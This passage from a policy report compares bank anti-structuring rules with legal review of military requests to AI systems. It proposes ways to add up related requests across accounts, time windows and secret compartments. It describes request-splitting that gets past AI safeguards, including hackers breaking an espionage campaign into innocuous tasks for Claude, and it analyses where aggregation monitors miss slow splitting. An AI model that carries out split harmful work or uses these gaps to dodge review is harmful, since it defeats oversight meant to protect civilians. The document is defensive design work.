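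A House committee had already voted 27 to 23 in July 2025 for a bill to raise the thresholds (Shetty, 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). Transparency International U.S. says that bill would raise the major-equipment threshold for close allies from $25 million to $105 million. A congressman's proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (Zinke, 2026) would raise that threshold to $55 million, and the one for other countries from $14 million to $30 million. The House passed its defence bill in July 2026, but the Senate had not begun debating one, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so no change made through the defence bill had taken effect.

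### 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency so that 22 arms transfers, worth about $8.1 billion, could go ahead without the usual congressional review. Most were for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of them, mainly because the Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes in Yemen were killing many civilians.

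The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) examined the emergency and, in the process, the smaller transfers that the department did not have to report to Congress. Parts of the public version were blacked out, but the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the committee's members the full text with a letter (Engel, 2020).

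The department had approved 4,221 below-threshold transfers to the two countries since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total. Some were components of precision-guided munitions, the type of weapon that worried Congress most. In 2018 and 2019, an under secretary told the Secretary of State that the department intended to approve more below-threshold transfers, despite congressional holds on larger transfers of similar items. The inspector general found this consistent with the Act, which requires no notice below the thresholds.

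So senior officials knew that they could send small quantities of things Congress was holding up in large ones. That does not establish that anyone split a large order, though some accounts treated it as settled. WorldECR (2020), a trade publication, reported that the department had been selling these munitions in component parts "so that each individual transfer fell below the threshold", but the inspector general did not attribute that purpose to anyone. Just Security's *State Dept. Inspector General Report* went further and argued that the inspector general's findings clearly showed the administration had circumvented the law in several ways. The inspector general had found that the emergency declaration met the Act's requirements, but had not judged whether there was really an emergency.

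There is some reason to doubt that most of the transfers were pieces of larger ones. They averaged about $2.65 million, less than a fifth of the lowest threshold for major equipment. Someone who wanted to move $11.2 billion in pieces just under $14 million would have needed about 800 transfers, and the department approved more than five times as many. Most were probably small for ordinary reasons, such as a customer ordering spare parts as needed.

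But a few hundred transfers of $13.9 million could sit among thousands of orders for spare parts without raising the average much. The inspector general gave only the totals. To find them, an investigator would need the amount and contents of every transfer, to check for bunching below the thresholds and for components that fit together into one weapon.

### More than 100 sales to Israel

In March 2024, the Washington Post reported that Israel had received weapons through more than 100 foreign military sales in the first five months of the Gaza war. The article, which The Day republished as *U.S. floods Israel with arms despite mounting alarm over war's conduct*, said the sales included thousands of precision-guided munitions and other bombs. Each sale was too small to require notice to Congress. The public had heard about only two other sales, $106 million of tank ammunition and $147.5 million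 of shell components, which became public because the administration had used emergency powers to approve them.

The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, replied that officials had followed the procedures Congress had set and had discussed arms for Israel with Congress more than 200 times since the war began. He told Responsible Statecraft that claims of splitting packages to avoid public scrutiny were "unequivocally false". Another official described the weapons as a mix of new sales and existing cases. If officials had agreed to some of the existing cases before the war, they could hardly have sized them to hide wartime deliveries.

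Former officials also told Responsible Statecraft that only about 2 percent of all arms transfers are large enough to require notice. At that rate, ordinary business would produce about two large sales alongside 100 small ones. The comparison is rough, since the 2 percent covers every buyer in peace and war, but it makes the number of small sales poor evidence of splitting.

The same figures don't rule out deliberate splitting either. A spokesman would deny it whether or not it had happened, and a few deliberate splits would go unnoticed among so many ordinary sales. Juries in the bank cases could infer purpose from a pattern because they saw the date and amount of every deposit, but nobody outside government has that record for the sales to Israel. If officials had turned a single Israeli request into several sales cases for no practical reason, that would be much stronger evidence than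 any total.

Even if nobody intended to evade the notice requirement, Congress received formal notice of two sales but not of more than 100 others, which Responsible Statecraft estimated could be worth over $1 billion together. For banks, the aggregation rule addresses this effect regardless of motive.

### Purchases and airstrikes

The law on defence purchasing comes closer to the law on structuring. Federal agencies may not split a purchase to use the simpler procedures for small purchases. When GAO audited government purchase cards at two Navy units in San Diego in 2001, it found that some cardholders had split purchases to avoid the $2,500 limit then in force. Someone who needed $6,000 of computer equipment could, for example, put three charges of $2,000 on the card.

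A split purchase is easier to establish than a split arms sale, because an auditor can see that one office bought the same goods from the same shop on the same day. The office also knew what it needed before it started buying. As with cash, raising the threshold reduces the temptation to split, but it also means that fewer purchases are checked. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that Congress has raised one such threshold, above which defence contractors must hand over certified cost or pricing data, from $2.5 million to $10 million.

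Some airstrikes have needed higher approval because they were expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them, so they may have seen little reason to avoid asking.

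A threshold like that has a weakness that the $10,000 one lacks. A teller counts the customer's cash, but the people who want to carry out a strike may also be the ones who estimate how many civilians it will kill. They could stay under the limit without splitting anything by estimating 29 deaths instead of 31, and adding requests together wouldn't correct the false estimate.

### Does legal risk add up?

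A bank can add one $9,000 deposit to another because a dollar is worth the same in both. Legal risk often can't be added this way. A single request to plan an attack on a hospital may be unlawful by itself, and a hundred requests to translate weather reports don't amount to a war crime.

Some quantities that matter to military lawyers can be added up, so the bank's method carries over well to them. They include the value of weapons, the number of bombs and the number of civilians an operation is likely to kill. Four strikes that are each expected to kill ten civilians are expected to kill 40 in total, whether a planner puts them in one document or four. Under the rule reported from Iraq, a single strike expected to kill 40 would have gone to Rumsfeld, but four separate strikes might not have.

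The difficult cases are those in which individual requests take on a different meaning when combined. One analyst might ask an AI system which cars are registered at an address, another might ask where one of those cars goes each week, and a third might ask when an armed drone will be overhead. Each request could be routine, but together they could amount to planning an attack on the driver. Unlike financial transactions, these requests have no amounts to add up and compare with a threshold.

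Military officials already make rules for combinations of details when they classify information. In a few politically sensitive arms sales, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency tells staff to treat a document as Confidential because it combines details such as the buyer, the weapon, the quantity and the price, even though staff may discuss each detail openly on its own. A rule for legal review could work similarly, but somebody would have to decide in advance which combinations matter, and a user might find one that nobody had thought of.

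Combining requests can also make a bad one look better. In judging an attack, lawyers weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If they judged ten strikes as one, the gains from nine could hide that the tenth would kill far too many civilians for what it achieved. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a city as if they were one. The United States hasn't ratified it, but any reviewer faces the same danger.

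This difference therefore remains for many requests. Adding requests together is a reasonable way to decide which ones a lawyer should see, but the lawyer would still have to judge both each strike separately and the operation as a whole.

### Who does the reviewer work for?

A bank customer can complain or move his money elsewhere, but he can't order the teller not to file a report. A military lawyer, however, may serve under the commander whose request she is reviewing, and that commander may influence her next posting.

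The State Department is a civilian body, but its inspector general's review of arms transfers shows how awkward this can be. The president removed the inspector general, Steve Linick, before the review was finished. The department then withheld significant parts of the classified annex from Congress, claiming executive privilege, and the acting inspector general wrote that her office was in no position to overrule it. According to CNN (2020), the department also had figures on the arms transfers redacted from the public report. This does not prove that Linick was removed because of the review, a question Engel was still investigating. But reviewers who know they could lose their jobs over a review have a reason to be careful.

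Banks, too, are less independent than they first appear, because they earn money from the customers they monitor and their compliance staff answer to managers who want the business. Military lawyers have some protection, since federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with their independent advice. On these facts alone, the two kinds of reviewer might not differ much in independence.

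A bank, however, also has to report to FinCEN, and regulators can fine it if it doesn't. Neither FinCEN nor the regulators work for the depositor. Military reviewers have nothing quite like this for everyday requests, but outside reporting is possible even for sensitive business. Under the arms-sales rules, officials can send Congress a classified notice if publicity would damage national security. According to MeriTalk, the House's 2027 defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, but if the department ran the programme, it would still be examining itself.

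This is probably the most serious difference between the two settings. Better software for finding related requests helps little if the person who receives the alert can't safely act on it. A government could reduce the difference by sending some alerts to people outside the requester's chain of command, though bank rules can't settle that organisational choice.

### Divided work and separate secrets

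Most bank customers have no reason to split a large deposit, so a split deposit attracts attention. In a military headquarters, however, people routinely divide large tasks. Intelligence staff study the target, planners choose the weapons, supply officers arrange fuel, and each group might consult an AI system about its own part. A system that flagged divided work as suspicious would therefore flag nearly everyone.

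The closest banking comparison is a shop that deposits about $9,000 every evening. An analyst clears the shop because its deposits fit its trade. She could clear most military staff work in a similar way, because the pieces usually come together in a plan that a lawyer sees before anyone acts. She should be more concerned about pieces that never come together for review, and even more so if a lawyer had refused the whole request and parts of it then came back separately, much as Dennis Hastert switched to smaller withdrawals after his bank questioned the large ones.

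Dividing work thus makes bad intent much harder to infer, but it is less of an obstacle to adding requests together. A bank can combine three deposits without accusing the customer of anything. A military system could likewise show a lawyer all the requests for one operation without implying that anyone had tried to avoid legal review.

It could do that only if it could link the requests, and secrecy may prevent this. Two units can contribute to the same operation without permission to know about each other, like two banks that each receive one deposit. Under the rules for arms sales, for example, when officials decide that an unclassified sale needs Confidential handling, staff first enter it in the computer system under a masked country code, such as "XX", to hide the buyer. Anyone adding up sales by country would presumably miss it until staff replaced the code.

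Unconnected banks are competitors, and share information about suspicious customers only if they choose to. The military has an advantage here because a defence ministry can order all its units to send their records to one office with clearance to see them. The combined records would be extremely sensitive, and some units would resist contributing. Secrecy makes linking records harder for the military, but not impossible, and a determined ministry could do better than the banks have.

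### What a delay can cost

A bank can accept a customer's cash first and report it later, so the customer loses only a few minutes at the counter. Legal review of a military request usually has to happen before anyone acts on the request, and soldiers under fire may not be able to wait for it.

The delay matters less for many other requests. Arms sales to most countries already come with 30 days' notice, and a plan for next month can probably wait a day. For urgent requests, one option is to act first and explain immediately afterward. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president skip the waiting period in an emergency if he gives Congress a detailed justification.

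The history of that exception is a warning, though, because officials once used it rarely and now use it every year. Three presidents used it once each between 1979 and 1990, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General, and nobody used it again until 2019. The Congressional Research Service lists further uses in every year from 2022 to 2026. In May 2026 the administration invoked it for more than $8.6 billion of sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, according to Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026). Several of the buyers were at war or under attack, so the frequency doesn't establish misuse.

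An official who invokes an emergency exception at least has to put a reason in writing, which somebody can check later. Splitting a request leaves several routine-looking entries and no explanation. A fast, recorded exception might therefore reduce the temptation to split.

However, checking later is a poorer substitute for prior review in war than in banking. The government could return the money it wrongly seized from Carole Hinders, but nobody can reverse an airstrike. This difference remains for any action that is both urgent and irreversible, because people can die whether the military waits for review or skips it.

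### Have military users split requests to an AI system?

There appears to be no public evidence that military users have split requests to an AI system to avoid legal review. That is only mildly reassuring, because records of such requests would normally be secret, and a successful split would look like routine work even to someone who could read them.

The nearest public case involves outside attackers. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against other organisations. They had broken their attacks into small tasks that seemed innocent separately, so that Claude would carry them out without being told the overall purpose. The case is good evidence that splitting can work against an AI system, but it doesn't show how often people inside a military organisation would try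 it. Unlike the hackers, a soldier or official would be evading his own organisation's lawyers, with his name on the account and his career at risk.

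## How could a military AI safeguard add up related requests?

AI companies already link accounts and read their requests together when they investigate misuse of their public products. On a classified military network, though, the company that supplied the model may not see any requests, so the military would have to do most of the adding up.

### How AI companies link accounts

People have misused AI systems by dividing harmful work into tasks that each look harmless. A company that judges each request separately can miss this, so investigators also look at what an account, or a group of accounts, has done over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about how the company handles misuse of Claude, describes the usual steps. Detection software, staff or outside partners notice something worrying. Investigators review the activity to understand what the person was doing and, if the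 evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and produced a summary of each account. A summary is a simple way to bring an account's requests together so that someone can judge them as a whole.

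Linking one account to another takes more evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that sought help with phishing. In at least one case, somebody had reportedly used the same email address to register an account and to send phishing messages. Matching text can also help. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces posts from six X accounts that matched a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT account.

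Other links are too weak to rely on. OpenAI noticed that an X account in one influence campaign had posted images that fake accounts from an earlier campaign had also shared. It decided this wasn't enough to connect the two campaigns conclusively, since anyone can repost a picture.

Sometimes behaviour is the only evidence investigators have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The affiliates used their own tools and seemed unconnected, but investigators concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. One attacker also used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, during which anyone who looked only at the account name would presumably have blamed the victim.

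OpenAI often bans linked accounts together. Examples in its 2026 reports include a network that posed as a dating agency (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*) and a cluster that promoted a supposed community of experts (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*). But each company sees only its own product, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that the same people may use different AI models at different stages. Tips from other companies partly make up for this. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared information of its own.

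These cases are good evidence that linking can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it goes wrong, because companies publish their successes and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

### What a supplier can see on a military network

American military staff use AI on both unclassified and classified networks. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes GenAI.mil as a secure platform with 3 million civilian and military users, where several companies offer models. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved OpenAI's product there for unclassified work in August 2026, after months of security testing. The more sensitive requests are presumably on the classified networks. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and that defence and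 security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The most detailed public account of what a supplier can see comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor. It records risk scores for users' prompts but can't block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

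Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court this and said it had no "kill switch". Its usage policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the district court called that policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

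The department wanted those two restrictions removed and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of a parallel case, reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law in September, and that the case was ongoing in November. Claude's future on military networks is therefore uncertain, but any supplier that provides a model on the same terms would also be unable to see how people use it.

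OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says its models for classified work run only in the cloud, along with safeguards that the company controls. These include classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into types such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part. The company says this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody uses its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

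If so, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic could. But a classifier might check each request separately and miss what the requests add up to, and OpenAI doesn't mention comparing different users' requests in its description. That description is also the company's own defence of a controversial deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

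The contracts settle little of this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, covered a classified deployment.

In one document in the release, the department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if it was only a draft, it suggests that the department dislikes models that refuse requests. This would make some safeguards hard to introduce,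 but it would affect a running total less, because a system can count requests without refusing any.

### Two accounts and 270 names

The proposal below for what to count, for how long and who should keep the record is original to this report and adapts the bank rules. It doesn't come from the Pentagon or an AI company, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose a military organisation lets staff ask an AI system for lists of people linked to suspected militants, and requires a lawyer to review any list of more than 50 names. Two accounts each request 45 names a day for three days, and no name appears twice. These requests trigger a review only if the system adds up names across days or across accounts.

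| What the system adds up | Total names | Legal review? | Most names each account could request per day without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one day | 45 | No | 50 |
| Two linked accounts, one day | 90 | Yes | 25 |
| One account, three days | 135 | Yes | 16 |
| Two linked accounts, three days | 270 | Yes | 8 |

In this example, the system could catch the pattern either by linking the accounts or by counting requests over a longer period. If each account had asked for only 20 names a day, linking them for one day would give 40, which is under the limit. The three-day total for one account would be 60, so counting over three days would catch it. The last column assumes that both accounts request the same number every day for three days. Using both methods cuts the number of names each account can request from 50 a day to eight.

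The linked total passes 50 on the first day, when the second account makes its request. By then the first account has received 45 names, and the system can't take back a list that somebody has read. The lawyer should therefore see those names as well as the request that pushed the total past 50, in case somebody is about to act on them.

None of these totals is evidence of bad intent, because the accounts may belong to two analysts sharing the work on a long list. The rule should also apply only to lists where size matters. If it covered every list of names, lawyers would have to review staff rotas and vaccination schedules, and the false alarms would soon make the rule useless.

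### Counting people without counting them twice

The system should count the people in its answers, not just the names in the requests. A request for "everyone seen at this address last month" contains no names, but the answer might contain 80 people. Counting this way also works when a request returns fewer people than the user expected.

Nor should it count the same person twice. If two accounts ask for sets of people *A* and *B*, the number of different people is

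> people in *A* + people in *B* − people in both

If the two analysts' first lists of 45 had 30 names in common, they would cover 60 different people (45 + 45 − 30), and a lawyer would still need to review them. With 40 names in common, the total would be exactly 50, which is within the limit. If both analysts asked for the same 45 people every day, adding up the lists would give 270 by the third day, although they covered only 45 different people.

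Removing duplicates depends on recognising a person under different spellings. One list might have "Mohammed" and another "Muhammad", and two different men might have the same full name. If the system fails to match two spellings, it counts one person twice and may trigger an unnecessary review. If it merges two men with the same name, the total is too low and a needed review may not happen. Dates of birth or existing intelligence file numbers would reduce both mistakes. When the match is uncertain, it seems safer to count two people, since an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed one.

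Other quantities need separate counts. A request that proposes targets might add to a count of targets, and one that estimates civilian deaths might add to a count of expected deaths. Combining the counts would require deciding how many names equal one target, and there is no sensible way to do that.

For everything else, a safeguard could add up risk scores, which Claude Gov already records. If each score were an accurate probability, between 0 and 1, that a request belongs to something unlawful, the sum of the scores would be the expected number of such requests. A hundred requests each scored 0.01 would total 1, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one belonged to something unlawful would be about 63 percent.

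But the sum mostly measures how busy people are. An interpreter who requests 200 routine translations, each scored 0.01, would total 2, while a user who makes a single request scored 0.9 would total only 0.9. It would be better to flag any single high score, and to compare the number of moderately high scores for each person or operation with the number for similar work elsewhere.

Adding up the scores of related requests can still give a misleadingly low total, because the requests aren't independent. Five requests about the same raid may all score low because each omits the same important fact.

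### How long should the count last?

Copying the one-business-day rule for cash would be a mistake, because the two analysts could each collect 45 names a day indefinitely, as long as nobody linked their accounts. The table applies four kinds of window to the requests of one analyst, who asks for 45 new names on each of the first three days and none on the next three.

| Day | Fixed one-day total | Rolling three-day total | Total that halves each day | Total for the whole operation |
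|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 | 68 | 90 |
| 3 | 45 | 135 | 79 | 135 |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 39 | 135 |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 20 | 135 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 135 |

The rolling total drops a name abruptly when it turns three days old. A fading total reduces its weight gradually. If *x*ₜ is the number of new names on day *t* and *r* is the share of yesterday's total that remains, then

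> *F*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *r* × *F*ₜ₋₁

The table uses *r* = 0.5. When someone asks for a name again, the system can restore that name's full weight instead of counting it as another person.

A fading total never resets all at once, so a user gains less by waiting for a particular day. But both this method and a rolling window allow steady requests at a low enough daily rate. Someone who requests *x* new names every day eventually has a fading total close to *x* ÷ (1 − *r*), so when *r* is 0.5, a limit of 50 allows 25 names a day indefinitely, or 750 in 30 days. A three-day rolling window with the same limit allows 16 a day, or 480 in 30 days. Slower fading is stricter, and when *r* is 0.9 the limit allows only five a day, or 150 in 30 days.

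Only the operation total stops analysts from exceeding the limit by spreading their requests over time. It allows 50 people altogether, whether the analysts ask for them in one afternoon or over a year. A total also suits the legal question better, because a lawyer will usually want to know how many people an operation affects, not how many names somebody looked up on a given day.

The operation total has practical problems. Some military operations last for years and would pass 50 names in the first week. After a lawyer reviews a list, the system needs a new limit, perhaps the number of people she approved plus a small allowance. Otherwise, every later name will send the file back to her. Someone also has to decide when an operation starts and ends. If staff close one operation and open another against the same people, the new one should start from the old total.

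Many requests won't belong to a named operation. For those, a rolling 30-day total seems a reasonable fallback, with a higher limit to allow for the longer period. The organisation would have to base that limit on its own records, because a figure that suits an intelligence unit could overwhelm a supply office.

### Which requests belong together?

The simplest approach is to link requests from the same account. A military platform can do this more reliably than a public chatbot because it can require staff to log in under their real identities. But colleagues may share an account, one person may have accounts on several networks, and a stolen key can make one person look like another. The system should at least link all of each person's accounts.

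The safeguard should also link AI agents to the people who start them. The district court's order notes that Claude can act as an agent, carrying out tasks without constant direction from a user. An officer could start ten agents in a morning, each with its own list to compile. Their requests should all count towards the officer's total, as a bank adds up deposits that several helpers make for one customer.

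Linking requests by unit is easy but crude. A headquarters with hundreds of staff could request more than 50 names in a morning without any two people working on the same thing. The system would also miss the connection between two analysts in different units who were preparing the same raid, and would count their requests separately. Unit membership is better used as supporting evidence that requests are related, for instance when two people in the same small team ask for lists from the same town within an hour.

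The operation that the requests support is the closest equivalent to the beneficiary of a cash deposit. In the 50-name example, an operation number on both accounts' requests would be enough to produce the total of 270. The system could ask for this number whenever a request involves people or targets. Staff will sometimes omit it or enter the wrong one, by accident or on purpose, so the system should compare what they enter with the request's content. If an analyst labels a request as training but the names match those in a live operation, somebody should check the label.

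Linking by target means grouping every request about the same person, place or vehicle, whoever made it. This helps when several people each ask for a little information about the same person. It wouldn't help with the 270 names, because no two requests share a name. A good system would therefore link by both operation and target, and keep the two results separate.

The companies' cases suggest how much weight to give different clues. A shared operation number, or a file that passes from one analyst's answer into another's request, is like the matching comments on X. An interest in the same city is more like the reposted pictures, and shouldn't be enough to combine two people's totals. The system should also require a direct link between each request and the operation or target, because following chains of acquaintances would soon put strangers in the same group.

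The count should cover every AI model on the platform. If one analyst uses OpenAI's model and the other uses Google's, each supplier could see only 45 names a day, even with full access to its own records. Unconnected banks have the same problem, but here it would arise inside a single organisation. GenAI.mil already offers several companies' models in one place, so a counter in the platform should be able to add up requests across all of them.

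### Who should keep the record?

A supplier is the wrong organisation to keep the total of related requests. It may be unable to see the requests, and at most it sees those sent to its own model. It also depends on the military for business. The department objects to suppliers having a say in operations. One of its officials complained that Anthropic had sought an "approval role", although the district court found no evidence that the company wanted anything beyond its usage policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its contracts for AI services. That term leaves the government to judge what is lawful, so the government needs the records to do so.

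OpenAI seems content with a limited role. In its July 2026 principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says that companies like OpenAI should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". A supplier could still help by designing its model to list the people in each answer in a form the counter can read, and by having its cleared staff test whether the totals are right.

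The harder choice is how to count across secrecy compartments, which keep groups of people from knowing about each other's work. If the two analysts are in different compartments, a count within each compartment would find one analyst's 135 names over three days but miss the other's. There are three main ways to connect the counts, and each reveals different information.

One option is to send every request to a central office whose staff have clearance for all the compartments. This gives the most accurate count and lets a lawyer see the full context. However, the office would then compile the longest list of people, and the safeguard is meant to prevent long lists from being compiled.

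Another option is for each compartment to send only its totals. If one reports *a* people and another reports *b*, the number of different people must lie between the larger of the two figures and *a* + *b*. After the first day, two reports of 45 mean that the operation has covered between 45 and 90 people, so a review may or may not be due. The minimum can't pass 50 unless one compartment has passed it by itself. The office can use the totals to decide where to ask questions, but it can't tell from them whether two compartments have passed the limit together.

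The compromise is to send codes instead of names. Every compartment would use the same secret key to convert names into codes, so a given name would always produce the same code. The central office could then count the different codes and get 270 without seeing the names. Compartments could encode operation numbers the same way, so the office could tell when two compartments were working on the same operation without learning what it was.

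Codes have weaknesses too. Anyone with the key can convert a guessed name and check whether its code is on the list, so the counting office shouldn't hold the key. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" would produce different codes unless the compartments agreed on spellings or used file numbers. The office could report only that the total had passed 50. Someone with clearance for both compartments would then have to read the requests to judge whether the names mattered.

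For most operations, it seems best to start with codes and allow full access only after a total passes the limit. An office outside the commanders' control should run the count, because a commander who can edit the record can also lower the total. The record has to last at least as long as the window. For an operation total, that means keeping the codes until the operation ends, and probably for some time afterwards so that an inspector can check them.

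Departments are not required to build any of this. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but it is unclear what safeguards the company has in mind. A law could require a record of combined requests without specifying the number 50 or the length of the window, much as the Bank Secrecy Act left the $10,000 figure to Treasury.

### What a total can't catch

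A count also misses requests that could be unlawful only in combination, like the questions about a driver's car and an armed drone. Suppose one analyst asks the AI system to clean up a file of phone locations that the military bought from a data company, another asks which phones spend most nights at one address, and a third asks where one of those phones was last Sunday. The count of names might be zero, even though the analysts have together tracked one person from home to church.

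If that person is American, this may violate OpenAI's contract, whose published terms prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the department has bought. But the phone might belong to a soldier whose family has reported him missing, and the same three requests would then be part of a search for him. Counting the requests more carefully wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge what the requests are for as a group.

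The combination may also be unintentional. During the contract negotiations, Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In a brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, also described how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it. OpenAI's terms cover intentional surveillance, so an accidental combination might not breach them. A reviewer should therefore consider what someone could do with all the answers together, as well as what anyone intended.

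AI companies already make this kind of judgement about their public products. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. On their own, these requests would look like routine office work. But the accounts also used ChatGPT to generate social media posts for an operation that relied on invented personas, and to polish work reports that discussed how the operation protected itself. Reading all the requests together made the purpose of the formatting much clearer.

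A military system could similarly collect everything that staff had asked about one target or operation, summarize it, and show the summary alongside the purpose that a commander had approved. If the approved purpose was to find a missing soldier, and the requests had moved on to the people he met, the lawyer could ask why. Anthropic produced similar summaries for banned accounts, but the military summaries would each cover a target or operation instead of an account, and someone would read them before any harm occurred.

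The system could also count the kinds of information it has given out about each person. Who someone is, where he lives, when he leaves home and what weapons are nearby would count as four kinds. Reaching three could prompt a review. This would catch some combinations that a count of names misses, but it would also flag nearly every properly planned strike, since planners need all of that information. The rule would be more useful if it applied only to operations that no lawyer had yet reviewed.

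An AI model could write the summaries, because no legal office has time to read every request from 3 million people. But a model can make unrelated requests sound like a plan, or leave out the detail that explains them. It may also have no record that an analyst took one of the answers and finished the work by telephone. The lawyer should get the original requests with the summary, and be able to ask the people who made the requests what they were trying to do.

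## What would false alarms cost in a military setting, and what should an alert do?

A false alarm here means an alert on work that didn't need a lawyer, such as the ordinary requests of a busy unit. An alert can be correct even if the lawyer approves every request in the combined set, because the review threshold exists to show her large requests, and many large requests are lawful. The frequency of false alarms depends mostly on the threshold and the length of the aggregation window.

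### Why a longer window needs a higher limit

Suppose an honest unit that screens travellers at a checkpoint asks an AI system for 30 names a day. Under the 50-name limit from the earlier example, the unit never triggers a review if the system counts each day separately, but it triggers one on the second day, at 60 names, if the system adds days together.

The limit therefore has to rise with the window, but it shouldn't rise in proportion. A limit of 1,500 names over 30 days would not flag the checkpoint, but it would also let a splitter collect 50 names every day, as the one-day limit did.

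A better limit takes advantage of the fact that busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Suppose honest daily totals have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and that they are independent, so a busy Monday doesn't make a busy Tuesday any more likely. Over *w* days the average total is *wm*, but its standard deviation is only *s*√*w*. The limit can then be

> *wm* + 3*s*√*w*

Setting the limit at three standard deviations is a convention from factory quality control. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, describes it as the common setting for charts that check one measurement at a time. If the totals follow a bell curve, an honest unit will exceed this limit in about one check out of 740, so an organisation that checked 1,000 units every day would get one or two false alarms a day.

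Now suppose a splitter adds *d* names a day to a unit's normal work. The extra names come to *wd*, and they reach the limit on average when *wd* = 3*s*√*w*, which gives

> *w* = (3*s* ÷ *d*)²

The table uses a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Window | Limit | Limit per day | Extra names a day that reach the limit on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 days | 180 | 45 | 15 |
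| 9 days | 360 | 40 | 10 |
| 36 days | 1,260 | 35 | 5 |

Someone who adds 15 names a day reaches the limit after four days on average, having collected 60 extra names. Someone who adds five a day takes 36 days on average but collects 180. These times vary a good deal by chance, since the total on day four or day 36 is about as likely to be below the limit as above it.

A four-day window would seldom catch someone who adds five names a day, so the system would need several windows at once, and each would add some false alarms. The system could instead use a cumulative sum, or cusum, which keeps a running total of how far a unit has been above its normal level. SAS cites a finding that a cusum designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation, which in this example is someone adding ten names a day, does so about four times as fast as an ordinary chart. But neither method will detect splitting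 that is already part of the unit's normal level.

### What a surge does to the model

Military workloads on successive days aren't independent. In the Iran war, one busy day was a very good sign that the next would be busy too. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. That averages about 430 a day, less than half the first day's total. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes hundreds of strikes a day for the five weeks after the opening attack.

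When busy days come together, they don't cancel out. If the correlation between any two days is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total becomes

> *s*√(*w*(1 + (*w* − 1)*ρ*))

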